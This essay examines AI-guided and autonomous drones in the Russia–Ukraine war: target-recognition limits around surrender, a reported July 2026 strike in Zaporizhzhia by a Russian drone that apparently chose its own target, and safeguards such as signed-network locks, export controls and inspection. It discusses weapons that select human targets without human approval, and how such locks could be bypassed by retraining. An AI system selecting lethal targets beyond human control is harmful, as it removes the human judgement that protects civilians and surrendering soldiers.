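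The law protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but a network that recognises uniforms perfectly would still mark them as targets. Suppose a drone searches an area with 100 people: 20 soldiers it may attack, 10 wounded or surrendering soldiers, and 70 civilians. The table compares three invented networks. The one with errors misses 5% of soldiers and mistakes 5% of civilians for soldiers.

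| What the network marks | Soldiers it may attack | Wounded or surrendering | Civilians | Share of marks that are lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person, without error | 20 | 10 | 70 | 20% |
| Soldiers, with errors | 19 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 59% |
| Soldiers, without error | 20 | 10 | 0 | 67% |

More images of infantry could move a developer from the second row to the third, but going beyond 67% requires labelled examples of surrender and injury. The Ukrainian defence ministry lists no such category for Avengers Labs. UNITED24 Media writes that the videos show soldiers jumping and drivers swerving to escape a drone, which are examples of evasion rather than surrender.

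Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel, points out in the Slovenian article *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Pilots do not always show mercy either, but they can notice a white flag or a stretcher even if nobody labelled one in the training data.

According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, some experts argue instead that future weapons should be required to carry AI, because shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. That is a fair point against artillery, but Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, says that drones now inflict about 95% of Russian casualties along the front. An autonomous drone there would mostly replace a piloted one, which already has a camera and a person watching.

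### Sending a drone to search an area

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes two common uses for networks trained on the Avengers data. In the first, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course at the end of its flight. In the second, the drone enters a designated area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic".

The ministry does not explain what the mission logic may contain. The logic could have the drone send a picture and wait for an order, or strike at once. If the drone struck at once, a person would have approved the area and the type of target but not the individual target. If that type were infantry, the software would select which people to kill. Yurii Myronenko, the ministry's inspector general, told UNITED24 Media that the AI recommends an attack and the operator decides. If that applies to area searches, the drone needs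 a working link at the moment of attack, and jamming would often cut that link.

Ukraine has gone further in tests. Fedorov says a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio connection to a pilot, has taken part in strikes in occupied Crimea but is not in mass production (Kramer 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The targets were fuel storage and military equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

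Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a more serious claim that around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, ten Ukrainian drones cut their radio links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware repeats it as fact without adding a second source. The claim is believable given what the technology could do by then, but one developer's account is not enough to establish it.

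The AI-guided attacks that the ministry openly promotes still involve a pilot. Live Hindustan, an Indian news site, reported in October 2026 that the ministry had counted ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year. The report did not give the starting number. In a September trial, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The ministry said that a human decides when to use the technology.

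### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine. Kramer reports that Russian operators had programmed it to fly to the station, and that once close it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. Before reaching them, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

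The attack itself is well documented. On the day it happened, prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* reported the regional governor's announcement that two people had died and nine were injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* names the victims as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* notes that The Guardian counted only one death, but three is more credible because the victims are named.

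The evidence that the drone chose its own target comes from Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They say it flew in a group of about six, none of which sent radio signals. The drones had cameras and small commercial Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators also say data on the computers showed which kinds of object the drones had been trained to attack.

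The missing antennas make it very unlikely that anyone steered the drones by radio, but they do not show that software picked the target. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, and a camera and computer could have been used only to navigate by landmarks. The claim that the drone selected the tanks therefore depends mainly on the recovered data, which only the Ukrainian side has described.

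Independent confirmation is partial. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, which had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its product. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a broader claim than one about what this drone did.

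On 9 July, more than six weeks before the newspaper's report, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported the governor's announcement that Ukraine had shot down an autonomous drone of the same type, the Molniya. Ukrainian officials therefore did not invent the explanation for the newspaper, but the earlier statement also comes from the Ukrainian side.

Later coverage mostly retells the newspaper's report. On 25 August, senior UN and Red Cross officials declined to comment. In September, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said he was "horrified" by the reports, according to Global Issues' *AI* (2026). He dated the deaths to "last month", when the newspaper's story appeared, rather than to July, so he was probably relying on press accounts. The drone's software was probably meant to choose what to hit, but no outside investigator appears to have confirmed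 this.

Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Whether a human was in the loop depends on what counts as the engagement. Russian operators approved an attack on the station, much as a MaXon operator approves an attack on a radar track. But nobody approved the choice of the tanks, and without a link nobody could call the drone back when it flew towards people.

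The software was searching for an object, not for the people it killed. Human commanders had also decided that gas stations were worth attacking. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine* (2026) describes a campaign against gas stations that July, so a piloted drone might well have struck the same one. A pilot might have avoided the wall but could then have killed other people at the pumps.

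### Does defence prepare the way for attack?

The argument that interceptors lead to autonomous attacks on people has four premises. One is that work on interceptors produces the parts such attacks need. SkyFall's test supports this, but the order of events in this war does not show that interceptors were the cause. Russia has used the V2U, an attack drone with onboard object recognition, in combat since February 2025, nine months before SkyFall's first reported AI-assisted interceptions. The premise is stronger for a country such as Denmark, which might first buy this technology for air defence.

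Another premise is that retraining the software for use against people takes little work. This is plainly true if the software only has to detect a person. Training it to recognise surrender as well would take much more work, but an army that didn't care whether people were surrendering could skip that step.

The argument also assumes that success against drones gets armies used to less human control. Small Wars Journal warns that commanders may normalise practices that policymakers are still trying to regulate. Something like this is visible in air defence, where WIY Drones wants to automate the detonation that its pilots now trigger by hand. There is no documented case yet of a unit relaxing its rules for attacking people because its interceptors worked well.

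The last premise is that war gives armies strong reasons to take the step. Jamming cuts the links to piloted drones, and the pilots have become prime targets. Fedorov expects autonomous systems that attack targets to come before autonomous drones that fight each other. If he is right, work on attack will help develop defence at least as much as the reverse.

A defender of interceptors can reply that an army chooses the type of target separately from the rules for authorising a strike. A network trained only to mark Shaheds has no label for soldiers. An army can accept a single order at the start for strikes on uncrewed aircraft, but require a person to approve the camera image whenever people may be the target. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the UN disarmament office in Geneva, makes a related point in Mediafax's report, that AI can be part of an autonomous weapon but is not one in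 itself.

The reply is right about the technology. The main reason for speed in air defence doesn't apply to people either. An operator has about two seconds to decide when an interceptor meets a jet-powered drone head-on. A soldier walking at 5 km/h moves less than 3 metres in that time, and a drone can circle until someone decides. But an army that keeps a rule can later drop it, and a software update can then change every drone it owns.

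### What would enforce the separation

Dataset licences could restrict air-defence developers to images of aerial targets. The ministry could check compliance by testing each finished network on pictures of infantry before releasing it. These measures would prevent only careless or open reuse, because a company could later retrain the network to recognise people using ordinary photo collections. Ukraine also has little reason to insist on them, because it hopes that sharing the data will speed up development of its own autonomous systems.

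*Locked target classes* proposes building the limit into the drone. The manufacturer can design the computer to refuse any network it has not digitally signed, and a separate rule can block strikes close to the ground. The height rule would prevent some interceptions of low-flying Shaheds, but it would work even if the network made a mistake. These locks can restrain a buyer or a thief, but not the manufacturer, who holds the key, or an army that can order the manufacturer to use it.

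*Export controls* work better for complete interceptors than for the electronics inside them. The cheapest version of the computer found in the Russian drones costs $249, and Tom's Hardware writes that US controls on AI chips for data centres don't cover it. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the computers in Russia but can't track them after sale. The Insider reports that Ukraine found one in a Russian cruise missile, and that it was made in March 2025, long after Western restrictions began. Ukrainian authorities say about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. A trained network is even harder to stop at a border because it is only a file.

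Inspection has to cover the software as well as the aircraft. An inspector can compare the installed network with the version the lawyers reviewed, but the result holds only until the next update. According to Small Wars Journal, autonomous drones may leave no operator logs or video after an attack. Onboard recordings could help if the drone survives, and ground-station logs could help if it does not. Denmark's parliament could demand such records from its own forces, but Russia and Ukraine will not let each other's inspectors examine their drones during the war.

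Together these measures could help a government follow its own rule and catch those who break it. None would stop an army that has decided to let weapons attack people autonomously. Stopping such an army would take an international ban, such as the one the Red Cross proposes on autonomous weapons that target people, and states willing to enforce it.

### Armed groups and criminals

Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that it was only a matter of time before drones would attack infrastructure and people "all by themselves". He warned that even small terrorist groups and cartels would use AI-equipped drones as prices fell. He was seeking support for Ukraine, so he had a reason to stress the danger. But cheap computers and freely available detection software make his forecast plausible.

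Drones have spread, but there is no evidence so far that drones that choose their own targets have spread too. In Radio Tamazuj's *UN Human Rights chief Türk laments impact of drones in Sudan war*, Türk says that the warring parties, mainly a paramilitary group called the Rapid Support Forces, repeatedly struck power stations, dams and fuel tanks with drones. In *UN calls for drone regulation in conflict zones* (Ford, 2026), he says that drone attacks had killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan that year by June 2026. Nothing in these accounts suggests AI targeting. The Rapid Support Forces are also fighting a national army, so they are a poor guide to what a small terrorist cell or a cartel could do.

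There is no public evidence of criminals using self-targeting drones. Many criminals may not need the technology, since a pilot can steer an ordinary drone wherever nobody is jamming it. A gang that wants to kill a particular rival would need software that recognises him, not just a detector trained to find any person. The greater danger comes from groups that do not care whom they hit, because they would be least troubled by the errors that make such weapons unlawful for an army.

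Locks on complete interceptors are more useful against non-state groups than against states. A group that steals or captures a drone may not have engineers who can replace its computer and software, so a signature check could keep the group from using an air-defence weapon against a crowd. The check would not stop a group that builds its own drone from parts.
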